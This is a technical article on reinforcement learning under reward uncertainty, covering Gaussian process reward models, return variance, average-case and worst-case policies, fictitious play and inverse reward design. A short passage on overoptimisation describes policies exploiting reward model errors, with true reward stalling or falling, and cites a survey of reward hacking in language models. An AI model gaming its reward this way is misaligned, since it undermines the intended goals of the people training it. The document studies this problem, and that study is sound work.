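# Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Uncertainty, with Gaussian Process Reward Models

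## Learned rewards and Gaussian processes that report their own variance

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. In a board game, the designer can write down the reward as one for a win and zero otherwise. The reward is harder to specify for most tasks outside games. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving, so engineers collect human judgements and fit a function to them. This function, called a reward model, scores states, actions or responses in place of the true reward.

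A reward model is estimated from limited data, so it is more accurate in some regions than in others. An agent that optimises it strongly tends to end up in regions where the model is wrong. Reward-uncertain reinforcement learning replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over reward functions and chooses behaviour using the whole distribution. A Gaussian process suits this approach because it gives a variance for every prediction and a covariance for every pair of predictions.

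Here, the agent can predict the consequences of its actions and is uncertain only about their reward. Bayesian reinforcement learning, an older tradition that puts probability distributions on whatever the agent has yet to learn, more often deals with uncertainty about how the environment works. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online retailer who can calculate the profit from a sale but has to learn how customers respond to suggestions.

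### Policies, returns and occupancy vectors

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. It also has a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the expected return G(π) is the average return over runs of π.

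Rearranging the sum separates the policy from the reward. Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

d(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The list of these numbers for all state-action pairs is the occupancy vector d, and the list of rewards in the same order is the reward vector r. A visit to (s, a) at time t adds γᵗ r(s, a) to the return, so the expected return is a dot product:

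G(π) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) = d·r

If an agent stays in one state forever and repeats one action, with γ = 0.9, the entry for that state-action pair is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and all other entries are zero, so its return is ten times the pair's reward. Some works, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scale the entries to sum to one. This multiplies every return by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking of policies.

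Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the dot product geometrically to explain why slightly wrong rewards can do so much damage. The occupancy vectors of all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Expected return is a linear function on this solid, so finding the best policy is a linear programme and at least one best policy sits at a corner. Rotating the reward vector slightly usually leaves the best corner unchanged, but rotating it past a threshold moves the optimum to another corner, which may represent quite different behaviour.

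If an agent knows the transition probabilities, d has no uncertainty. All uncertainty about the return then comes from r, and the return is linear in r. A language model that answers prompts is a one-step case in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and d(x, y) is the probability of prompt x times the probability that the model gives response y to it.

### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

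Most reward models for language models come from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure, which links the choice to the reward through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of one unit gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of three units gives it a 95 per cent chance. Engineers then choose the parameters of the reward model, typically a language model with one numerical output, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

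In the next stage they train the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus a charge for change:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the trained policy's response probabilities have moved from it. The weight β sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and normalizes. Overestimating a single response's score by one unit therefore multiplies that response's odds by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A larger β reduces this factor and so limits how much the policy exploits errors in the reward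 model.

Training too far against a reward model causes overoptimisation, in which the model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the two rising together before they diverge. Karwowski and colleagues found a fall in true reward in 19.3 per cent of their experiments on small artificial MDPs with randomly drawn pairs of true and substitute rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimisation in language models across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round gains less than the one before.

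More comparisons help too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can improve on its reference policy in true reward. With M comparisons and a divergence from the reference policy of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model both to supply preference labels and to provide a stand-in for the true reward, called the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of those labels. For each smaller model, they generated 8,192 responses to every test prompt, simulated picking the highest-scoring response out of N, and recorded the gold reward at the best N.

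The peak closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40 per cent over that five-hundredfold increase in data. For the smallest model with error-free labels, this fit explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 80.3 per cent for the square root of M. Log M fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

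The derivation assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. Real reward models do generalise, and the experiment tested them on prompts that were not in their training data. Every reward model involves some assumption about how far evidence about one response bears on another, and in a Gaussian process the kernel specifies it explicitly.

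### A distribution over reward functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely (Rasmussen and Williams, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, 2006). Modellers usually set the mean function to zero before seeing data. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. For a reward model, x can be a state, a list of features of a state-action pair, or a numerical representation of a response.

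The textbook's running example is the squared-exponential kernel. With unit variance and unit length-scale it is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

The covariance between two inputs is 1 when they are at the same place, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. The length-scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably, and it determines how far from a rated input a single rating still affects predictions.

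Suppose now that people have rated n inputs. Let y be the vector of their ratings, K the n × n matrix of kernel values between the rated inputs, k(x) the column of kernel values between a new input x and the rated ones, σₙ² the variance of the noise in a rating, and I the identity matrix. Conditioning on the ratings gives another Gaussian process, the posterior, with mean and covariance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

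Σ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x′)

The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings. The covariance is the prior covariance minus a term for the information in the ratings, and setting x′ = x gives the variance at x.

For example, suppose the input is a point on a line and the only observation is a noiseless reward of r = 1 that a rater gives at x = 0. The matrix K is then the number 1, the posterior mean is exp(−x²/2), and the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−x²).

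| Input x | Posterior mean of the reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.000 |

At x = 0 the model has no uncertainty about the reward. The good rating there raises the expected reward at x = 1 to 0.607, but the standard deviation is 0.795, so there is still a 22 per cent chance that the true reward at x = 1 is negative. At x = 3 the mean is near 0 and the standard deviation is near 1, almost the same as before any ratings.

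The ratings y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the covariance. If the rater had given 5 instead of 1, the mean at x = 1 would be 3.03, but the standard deviation would still be 0.795. Rasmussen and Williams note in the chapter *Regression* that this is a general property of Gaussian distributions. The variance depends on where the data lie, not on the values observed there, so an experimenter can calculate how much a rating would reduce the variance before asking for it. However, a reward of 5 is five prior standard deviations from zero, which is a reason to doubt the prior, and the posterior variance doesn't reflect that doubt. Ratings can affect the variance only indirectly, when the modeller uses them to choose the length-scale or other kernel parameters. A small variance therefore indicates that there are data nearby, but it indicates accuracy only if the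 kernel suits the true reward.

### Lack of data and disagreement between raters

The posterior covariance Σ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. The noise variance σₙ² measures aleatoric uncertainty, the variation in the judgements themselves, such as disagreement between raters, that remains however much data is collected. Igoe (2021), in *Gaussian Processes & RL*, makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning in general, between randomness inherent in the environment and uncertainty about which environment the agent is in.

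The example shows the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose each rating at x = 0 has independent noise with variance 0.25. After one rating, the variance of the reward itself at x = 0, which is the epistemic part, is 0.20, and the variance of the next person's rating is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. After a hundred ratings, the epistemic variance has dropped to 0.0025, but the next rating still has a variance of just over 0.25 because the aleatoric noise is unchanged. More ratings at x = 0 also have little further effect on the uncertainty at x = 1, where the standard deviation of the reward never falls below 0.795 however many people rate x = 0. Reducing it further requires ratings at other points.

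Recent reward models for language output variances of both kinds, which can be confused because they share the same vocabulary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fits a mean score and a variance to each response, with the variance capturing how much human preferences vary. Unlimited data would determine this variance exactly but would not reduce it. To predict which of two responses is preferred, the model divides the gap between their means by the square root of their summed variances and converts the result into a probability. If the gap is 1 and each response has a standard deviation of 0.5, the response with the higher mean is preferred about 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent if each standard deviation is 2.

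*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) addresses epistemic uncertainty. Its reward model returns a utility score and a confidence score for each response, which are used to build a Beta distribution over the probability that one response beats the other. The mean comes from the utilities, and the concentration reflects the amount of evidence. For example, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 in the first case, where there is hardly any evidence, and 0.05 in the second, where there is strong evidence that raters are split.

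An agent that aims to maximize average reward should be cautious where it has little data. An even split among many raters is no reason for caution, because the average is then well established. An agent that lowers the score of every contested response will avoid controversial topics and may still enter unexplored ones.

A GP model infers how much of the variation in the data is signal and how much is noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refitted the remaining parameters with the length-scale fixed at wrong values. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the model explained the data as a slowly varying function plus a lot of noise. With a length-scale of 0.3, the noise fell to 0.00005, and the model treated even small fluctuations as signal. Similarly, a reward model can interpret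 the same ratings as broad disagreement about a simple standard or as perfect agreement about a complicated one. The likelihood of the data clearly favoured the true parameters in this example, but it may favour them only weakly when there are few ratings.

### The variance of a return

Policies are judged by returns, and a return combines the rewards of many inputs. If r has a Gaussian posterior with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then any weighted sum of its entries is Gaussian as well. The expected return d·r is such a sum, so

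G(π) ~ N(dᵀμ, dᵀΣd)

The variance dᵀΣd reflects only uncertainty about the reward function, because d already accounts for chance events during a run. It is the sum of a term dᵢ²Σᵢᵢ for each input the policy visits and a term 2dᵢdⱼΣᵢⱼ for each pair of distinct inputs.

With the single rating at x = 0 and no discounting, a policy that visits x = 1 and x = 2 once each has an expected return of 0.607 + 0.135 = 0.742. The variances at the two inputs are 0.632 and 0.982, and the posterior covariance between them is 0.607 − 0.607 × 0.135 = 0.524. The variance of the return is then 0.632 + 0.982 + 2 × 0.524 = 2.66, and its standard deviation is 1.63.

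Treating the errors at the two inputs as independent drops the covariance term and gives a standard deviation of 1.27, which is too low. Adding the two standard deviations gives 1.79, which is too high because it assumes the errors always move together. The correct value is in between because the kernel makes the reward function smooth, so if the model overestimates the reward at x = 1, it probably overestimates it at x = 2 as well.

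Covariances can also reduce the uncertainty of a return. Suppose a policy visits x = −1 and x = 1, on either side of the rated point. The covariance between the rewards there is 0.135 − 0.368 = −0.233. Rasmussen and Williams show the same reversal of sign in their own example and attribute it to smoothness, since a smooth function that passes through the observed value and lies below the mean on one side tends to lie above it on the other. The errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the return is 0.89. It would be 1.12 if the rewards were independent, and the standard deviations of the two rewards add up to 1.59. A pessimistic agent that subtracted one standard deviation for each input visited would therefore penalize this policy nearly twice as much as the uncertainty of its return warrants.

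The covariances matter as much as the variances, and they matter most for policies that spread their visits widely, such as a language model that may put some probability on many responses. Suppose the model divides its probability equally among 100 responses, and the error in each response's score has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel, and the standard deviation of the policy's expected reward is 0.10. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.71. A reward model that overrates long answers makes correlated errors like these, and averaging over many long answers does not remove the shared error.

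Many practical methods nevertheless keep only the variances. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, treats the fitted reward as the true reward plus a Gaussian error, with a separate variance for each prompt-response pair. Igoe counts restricting epistemic uncertainty to single state-action pairs among the sacrifices that workable methods make. Igoe also calls Gaussian processes a "conceptual gold-standard" for judging these methods, even though the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of data points and a suitable kernel is hard to find.

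### Comparisons and the variance of a difference

Ratings on a fixed scale determine the reward function's values at the rated inputs, but comparisons leave an additive constant undetermined. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to both leaves every choice probability unchanged. For language models, the constant may vary from prompt to prompt, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ by a function of the prompt alone give the same preferences and the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Practitioners often fix the constant by shifting the scores so that they average zero.

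Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this partial identifiability: several reward functions fit the data equally well, and even infinite data of the same type would not separate them. They consider the ambiguity harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use, for example if each yields a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

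A Gaussian process can take comparisons as data. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) treat a comparison of two inputs, a and b, as a noisy observation of r(a) − r(b). This difference is a weighted sum of rewards, and they prove that the posterior after observing any such sum with Gaussian noise is again a GP. Real answers are only a choice between a and b, so their noise is not Gaussian. They code each answer as 1 or −1, assume that its expected value equals the difference in reward, and approximate the noise as Gaussian.

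Suppose the running example uses a comparison instead of a rating, so that the noiseless observation is that r(0) exceeds r(2) by exactly 1, rather than that the reward at x = 0 is 1. The posterior means are then 0.5 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 2, and each reward has a standard deviation of 0.753. Each reward is highly uncertain on its own, but their posterior covariance equals the variance of each, so the two errors are identical and the difference between the rewards has no uncertainty. A penalty on the individual standard deviations would penalize both inputs for uncertainty that doesn't affect the choice between them.

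The same holds for whole policies. Choosing between π and π′, with occupancy vectors d and d′, means asking whether G(π) − G(π′) is positive. Lindner and colleagues show that this difference is Gaussian with mean (d − d′)ᵀμ and variance

Var[G(π) − G(π′)] = (d − d′)ᵀ Σ (d − d′)

For two policies that each visit a single input once, the formula reduces to Σ(a, a) + Σ(b, b) − 2Σ(a, b). Suppose one policy visits x = 1 and the other visits x = 2, given the original rating of 1 at x = 0. The difference in return has a mean of 0.471 and a standard deviation of 0.752. The positive covariance between the two rewards, which increased the uncertainty of their sum, reduces the uncertainty of their difference. The probability that x = 1 is the better choice is therefore 73 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the errors were independent. Adding a visit to x = 3 to both policies would increase the variance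 of each return but would not change the comparison, because the shared visit cancels in d − d′.

An unknown constant c added to every reward cancels in the same way if the two occupancy vectors have the same total, as they do in a discounted process that never ends. The constant adds c times the sum of the entries of d to the return of π. It also cancels for each prompt in language models, because the policy does not influence which prompts arrive. It does not cancel when one policy ends its run sooner than another. Comparisons of single states then cannot determine whether another step is worth taking, because adding a constant to every reward can turn a small loss per step into a small gain.

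## Average-case and worst-case policies when the reward function is unknown

A Gaussian posterior gives every policy a distribution of possible returns, but an agent has to follow one policy, so it needs a rule for ranking those distributions. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, study two rules, which choose the policy with the highest average return or the highest worst-case return. They consider a family of MDPs that share states, actions and transitions and differ only in the reward function. Their motivating example is a vehicle whose physics is the same for every passenger, although passengers weigh speed, safety and comfort differently. The designer knows a distribution over reward functions and must fix the policy before learning which one applies. The paper calls this distribution the prior, but it could also be the posterior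 of a reward model, because the derivation doesn't depend on where the distribution came from.

### Why the average case reduces to the mean reward

The occupancy vector d depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward. It therefore moves outside the average over reward functions:

E[d·r] = d·E[r]

The left side is the policy's return averaged over the distribution of reward functions, and the right side is its return under the mean reward function. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for the mean reward, and any standard algorithm can find it. With a Gaussian process, the mean reward is the posterior mean μ, and the variance dᵀΣd does not affect which policy is optimal. Adding a KL penalty does not change this, because the penalty does not depend on the reward.

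An average-case agent choosing between a certain reward of 1 and an uncertain reward with mean 1.01 and standard deviation 10 will take the uncertain one, despite a 46 per cent chance that it is negative. Lack of data can still affect such an agent through the mean. In the running example, where the only rating is a 1 at x = 0, the posterior mean falls towards zero with distance from that point, so the agent prefers the rated point without any explicit penalty for uncertainty. If the prior mean were 2, the agent would prefer unexplored inputs.

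The reduction also requires that the agent learn nothing about the reward while it acts. Suppose the agent in the running example sees each reward exactly and has n visits to make, without discounting. Staying at x = 0 earns n. The reward at x = 1 has a mean of 0.607 and a standard deviation of 0.795, so the larger of the two rewards averages 1.159. Trying x = 1 once and then keeping to the better input therefore earns 0.607 + 1.159(n − 1) on average, which is more than n once there are at least four visits. Because the policy's later visits depend on the reward it found, d can no longer be taken outside the average, and a larger variance makes trying x = 1 more valuable.

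### The worst case as a game

The worst-case policy maximises the smallest return over a set of candidate reward functions:

max over π of min over r of d·r

The least favourable reward function changes with the policy, so no single function chosen in advance can replace the set. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy and the other chooses a prior q over the reward functions. The first player's payoff is the policy's average return under q. A least favourable prior minimises the best achievable average return.

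If the second player moves last, it can put all the probability on the worst reward function for the chosen policy. The prior matters when neither player sees the other's choice. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that, for a finite set of environments and a finite horizon, the value of the game does not depend on who moves first. A randomized policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic policies, so the payoff is linear in the probabilities of that choice and in q, as von Neumann's minimax theorem requires. Their theory concerns known rewards and unknown transitions, but the same argument applies when only the rewards are unknown.

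*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) explains that the worst-case policy's average return is at least the value of the game under any prior on the candidate set, whereas a policy optimised for one chosen prior is only guaranteed to be best for that prior. The worst-case policy's guarantee does not extend beyond the candidate set.

### A bandit with 21 arms

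Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the two rules with a bandit, a problem with one state in which each action, or arm, yields a reward. The arms run from 0 to 20. The eleven possible goals, at 0 and at each position from 11 to 20, are equally likely. The reward is minus the squared distance between the chosen arm and the goal.

The average reward of arm a is −(a − 14.09)² − 27.4, where 14.09 is the mean of the goals and 27.4 is their variance. The best arm on average is therefore 14. In the worst case, the goal is at whichever end of its range is further from the arm, so the arm with the best worst-case reward is 10.

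| Arm | Average reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −44.1 | −100 |
| 11 | −36.9 | −121 |
| 14 | −27.4 | −196 |
| 15 | −28.2 | −225 |
| 16 | −31.0 | −256 |

Eysenbach and colleagues report arm 16 for the average case and arm 11 for the worst case. Squared distance gives positions 14 and 10, which would be arms 15 and 11 if the arms were numbered from 1, so it does not give the reported arm 16. Absolute distance with the same numbering would give both reported arms, because the average-case position is then the median goal, 15. The average-case and worst-case rules choose different arms under either distance.

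For the squared distance, if the prior puts probability p on goal 20 and 1 − p on goal 0, the best position is 20p and the average reward there is −400p(1 − p). This is lowest at p = ½, where it equals −100. Arm 10 also has a worst-case reward of −100, so the prior with p = ½ is least favourable, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. More generally, the best average reward under any prior is minus the variance of the goal (apart from rounding to a whole arm), so the least favourable prior is the one with the largest variance.

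Goals 11 to 19 have a combined probability of 9/11 under the original prior, but the worst-case policy gives them no weight. The worst-case arm would still be 10 if those goals did not exist, or if goal 0 had a probability of one in a million. A worst-case agent's behaviour depends only on which reward functions are candidates, and one extreme candidate can determine it.

Eysenbach and colleagues obtain the worst-case policy by training a Bayes-optimal policy for the least favourable prior. The theorem they rely on, from James Berger's textbook on statistical decision theory, also requires the policy's average loss under the prior to equal its largest loss. Arm 10 meets this condition. With absolute distance, however, every arm has an average reward of −10 when goals 0 and 20 are equally likely, so arm 0 is also Bayes-optimal, although its worst-case reward is −20. Kleine Buening and colleagues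 warn of the same problem in general. Several policies often tie at the least favourable prior, and the worst-case policy may have to be a mixture of them, so a learning algorithm that returns any one of the tied policies may return one with a poor worst-case reward.

### Cycling and fictitious play

Training for the worst case by repeatedly finding the worst reward function for the current policy and retraining on it does not converge on the bandit. If the agent starts at arm 0, the worst goal is 20, so it moves to arm 20. The worst goal is then 0, so it moves back. Each arm it visits has a worst-case reward of −400, and it never reaches arm 10.

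In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950, a player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves rather than to the latest one. Eysenbach and colleagues apply it as follows.

1. Average the priors from all earlier rounds, and train a Bayes-optimal policy for that average by running reinforcement learning on its mean reward.
2. For each reward function, average the returns of all the policies trained so far. This requires only a record of returns, so there is no need to store the old networks.
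3. Set the next prior to the one that minimises this average return, which can always put all its probability on a single reward function.
4. Repeat until the average prior stops changing, then train a final policy for it.

The agent on the bandit starts from arm 0 and breaks ties in favour of goal 0. It chooses arms 0, 20, 10, 7, 10, 12, 13, 11 and 10, in that order. Its first response to goal 20 is as extreme as before, but each round changes the average prior less than the last, so the swings around arm 10 narrow.

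Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies converge to an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) reviews the known bounds on the speed of convergence, measured by the duality gap, which is the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. With m strategies for one player and n for the other, the general bound after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For 21 arms and 11 goals the exponent is −1/30, so halving the bound takes about a billion times as many rounds.

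Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks as t^(−1/2), so that halving it takes four times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted the version of the conjecture that lets an adversary break ties in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), though their simulations of games with random payoffs were consistent with Karlin's rate. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) found a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues proved that the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/k) for any whole number k. In their game with 76 actions per player, the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

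These games are specially constructed, and the bandit behaves far better. But when the policy is a neural network, each setting of its parameters counts as a separate strategy, and a million 32-bit parameters have 2^32,000,000 settings. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the time to converge grows exponentially with the number of strategies. So the theorem rules out endless cycling if the agent finds exact best responses, but it gives no useful limit on training time.

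### A policy that takes the prior as an input

Training a policy to convergence in every round takes a lot of computation. Taking only a few learning steps per round takes less, but then the reward changes while the network is still adapting to it. Eysenbach and colleagues' more efficient version gives the policy and its value functions the prior q as an extra input, so one network can represent the responses to many priors. In each round, the algorithm samples several reward functions from the current prior, averages their rewards, and updates the network with TD3, which can learn from old data. Because the transitions do not depend on the reward, the algorithm can recompute the reward for every stored transition using the new mean reward function.

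In the published pseudocode for this version, the policy responds to the latest prior, and the next prior responds to the latest policy. The algorithm uses the average prior only at the end, as input to the finished network. This differs from fictitious play, and Robinson's theorem does not cover it. On the bandit, the priors would alternate between goals 20 and 0, as in naive training. Their average would still be the even split, so the final policy could choose arm 10 if the network, trained on pure priors, generalised correctly to a mixed one. This result depends on the losses being symmetric. If losses at goal 0 counted double, the priors would still alternate equally, and the best response to their average would be position 6.7, whereas the position that minimises the worst-case loss is 8.3.

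### The navigation experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested both rules on a point moving in a plane and on a simulated car, which cannot move sideways. Each starts at (−4, −4) and has to reach (4, 4), with nine zones in between. The reward for a step is the reduction in distance to the goal, plus or minus 10 if the step ends in one particular zone. The choice of zone and sign gives 18 reward functions. Without discounting, the distance terms add up to 11.3 on any route to the goal, so the penalty for a single step in a penalised zone nearly cancels the distance reward for the whole route.

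The average-case experiments used a uniform prior over the nine penalties, which makes the mean penalty for a step in any zone about 1.1. They compared training on the mean reward with domain randomisation, which draws one reward function per episode. The two methods have the same objective, but drawing reward functions adds noise to each update. Both methods reached the maximum return with the point agent, slightly faster when training on the mean, but neither reliably got the car to its goal.

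In the worst-case test, the prior-conditioned method found a policy for the point that maximised the worst-case return, while naive adversarial training cycled and never converged. The least favourable prior concentrated its penalties on the corner and centre zones, which Eysenbach and colleagues compare to a barricade. Neither method solved the car task, so the worst-case method's only success with a neural network was on the point in a plane. Eysenbach and colleagues had expected the car task to fail because the best worst-case return cannot exceed the best average return, and the learning algorithm had already failed on the average-case problem. The car results therefore provide no evidence about the game itself.

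Even that success is little help in choosing between the rules, because a route around all the zones earns 11.3 under every reward function and is therefore best both on average under the penalties and in the worst case. Under a uniform prior over all 18 functions, the bonuses and penalties cancel, and the best average return is again 11.3, the value of the game. The uniform prior is therefore also least favourable, but a policy that drives straight through the zones is optimal against it too, which is the tie that Kleine Buening and colleagues warn about.

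### Worst-case priors when the agent can learn

Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for worst-case priors in problems where the agent keeps learning as it acts. An opponent free to choose any environment could pick one where every reward is zero and all policies are equally bad, so they had the opponent maximise regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the true environment.

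One experiment used a two-armed bandit in which each arm pays out with an unknown probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior for each arm was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8), which puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 than a uniform distribution does. More arms or a higher discount factor made the worst prior narrower. Regret was highest when both arms had the same prior. No standard prior, such as the uniform one, was worst in general.

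They also drew five sets of 16 small environments and found that the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. In a harder problem with infinitely many possible five-state environments, they could only approximate the solution, but their policy was still the most robust across six test priors. Villin and colleagues applied the method to teamwork with unfamiliar partners, including a cooking task, and again found that training against a worst-case distribution gave more robust policies than training against a uniform one. The results favour worst-case training when nobody can justify a particular prior. However, a reward model fitted to human ratings indicates which reward functions are likely, and a pure worst-case rule ignores this information.

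### Inverse reward design

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, the designer supplies the candidate set. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer it from a reward function that the designer has written for a particular training environment. They call the written function a proxy and treat it as evidence about the true reward, assuming that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy that produces behaviour with a high true reward in that environment.

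Rewards are linear in a list of features, such as the number of steps on grass, with weights w. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy w̃ produces in training. The probability that a designer with true weights w picks this proxy is proportional to exp(κ w·φ̃), where κ expresses how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(κ w·φ̃) / Z(w)

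Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set of proxies can differ from the set of possible true rewards. Finding the behaviour for each proxy requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w). One method samples a limited number of proxies. The other treats φ̃ as if it came from κ expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

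Suppose the training environment contains no lava. The lava entry of φ̃ is then zero, as it is for every other proxy, so the weight on lava appears in neither the exponential nor Z(w), and its posterior equals its prior. A Gaussian process posterior likewise returns to its prior at inputs far from any rating. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the mean weight on lava is zero, and an average-case agent will drive across lava whenever that is the shortest way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the expected reward would discard the uncertainty they had inferred. They instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the path whose lowest reward across the samples is highest.

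"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps replaced 5 per cent of the cells with lava. The outcome measured was the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. Taking the proxy reward literally led the robot through lava, and inverse reward design largely prevented this. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training, but in testing lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The posterior did not settle which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

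Two harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted the proxy directly to these numbers, the results were similar to those of the simple versions. When the proxy used the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, because the classifier had to label lava as one of those three before any reasoning about rewards. A distribution over rewards therefore helps only if the features distinguish new terrain from familiar terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

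### Why the worst case needs a baseline

The additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined does not affect the average-case choice, but it can change the worst-case choice. Suppose that one sample gives actions 1 and 2 rewards of 3 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 5. The worst cases are 3 and 0, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 5 from both rewards in the second sample changes them to −1 and 0. These are now the worst cases, so the agent chooses action 2, although neither sample's ranking of the actions has changed.

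Comparing worst cases across reward functions requires a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. Fixing the reward of the initial state at zero makes the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. Fixing the average reward of the training behaviour at zero makes it try to reproduce that behaviour. The third option subtracts a measure of the total reward available under each sampled reward function. The training-behaviour baseline worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps. They expect the best choice to vary between problems. Using the best return available under each function as the baseline turns the objective into minimax regret.

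Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared taking the minimum over reward samples once for the whole path with taking it separately at every step. If one sample rewards dirt with 1 and grass with −1, and another does the reverse, a path with one step on each scores 0 by the first method and −2 by the second. The second method ignores the covariance between rewards, but it was substantially more robust in Lavaland. They suggest that this was due to their approximate posterior, since a single sample rarely contained the worst case for every terrain.

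The worst case over sampled rewards also depends on the number of samples. A Gaussian reward has no lowest value, so the worst case over the whole distribution is unbounded. On average, the lowest of ten draws is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a thousand is 3.24 below. Simply drawing more samples can therefore make an agent about twice as pessimistic, whereas a percentile objective sets the degree of caution explicitly.

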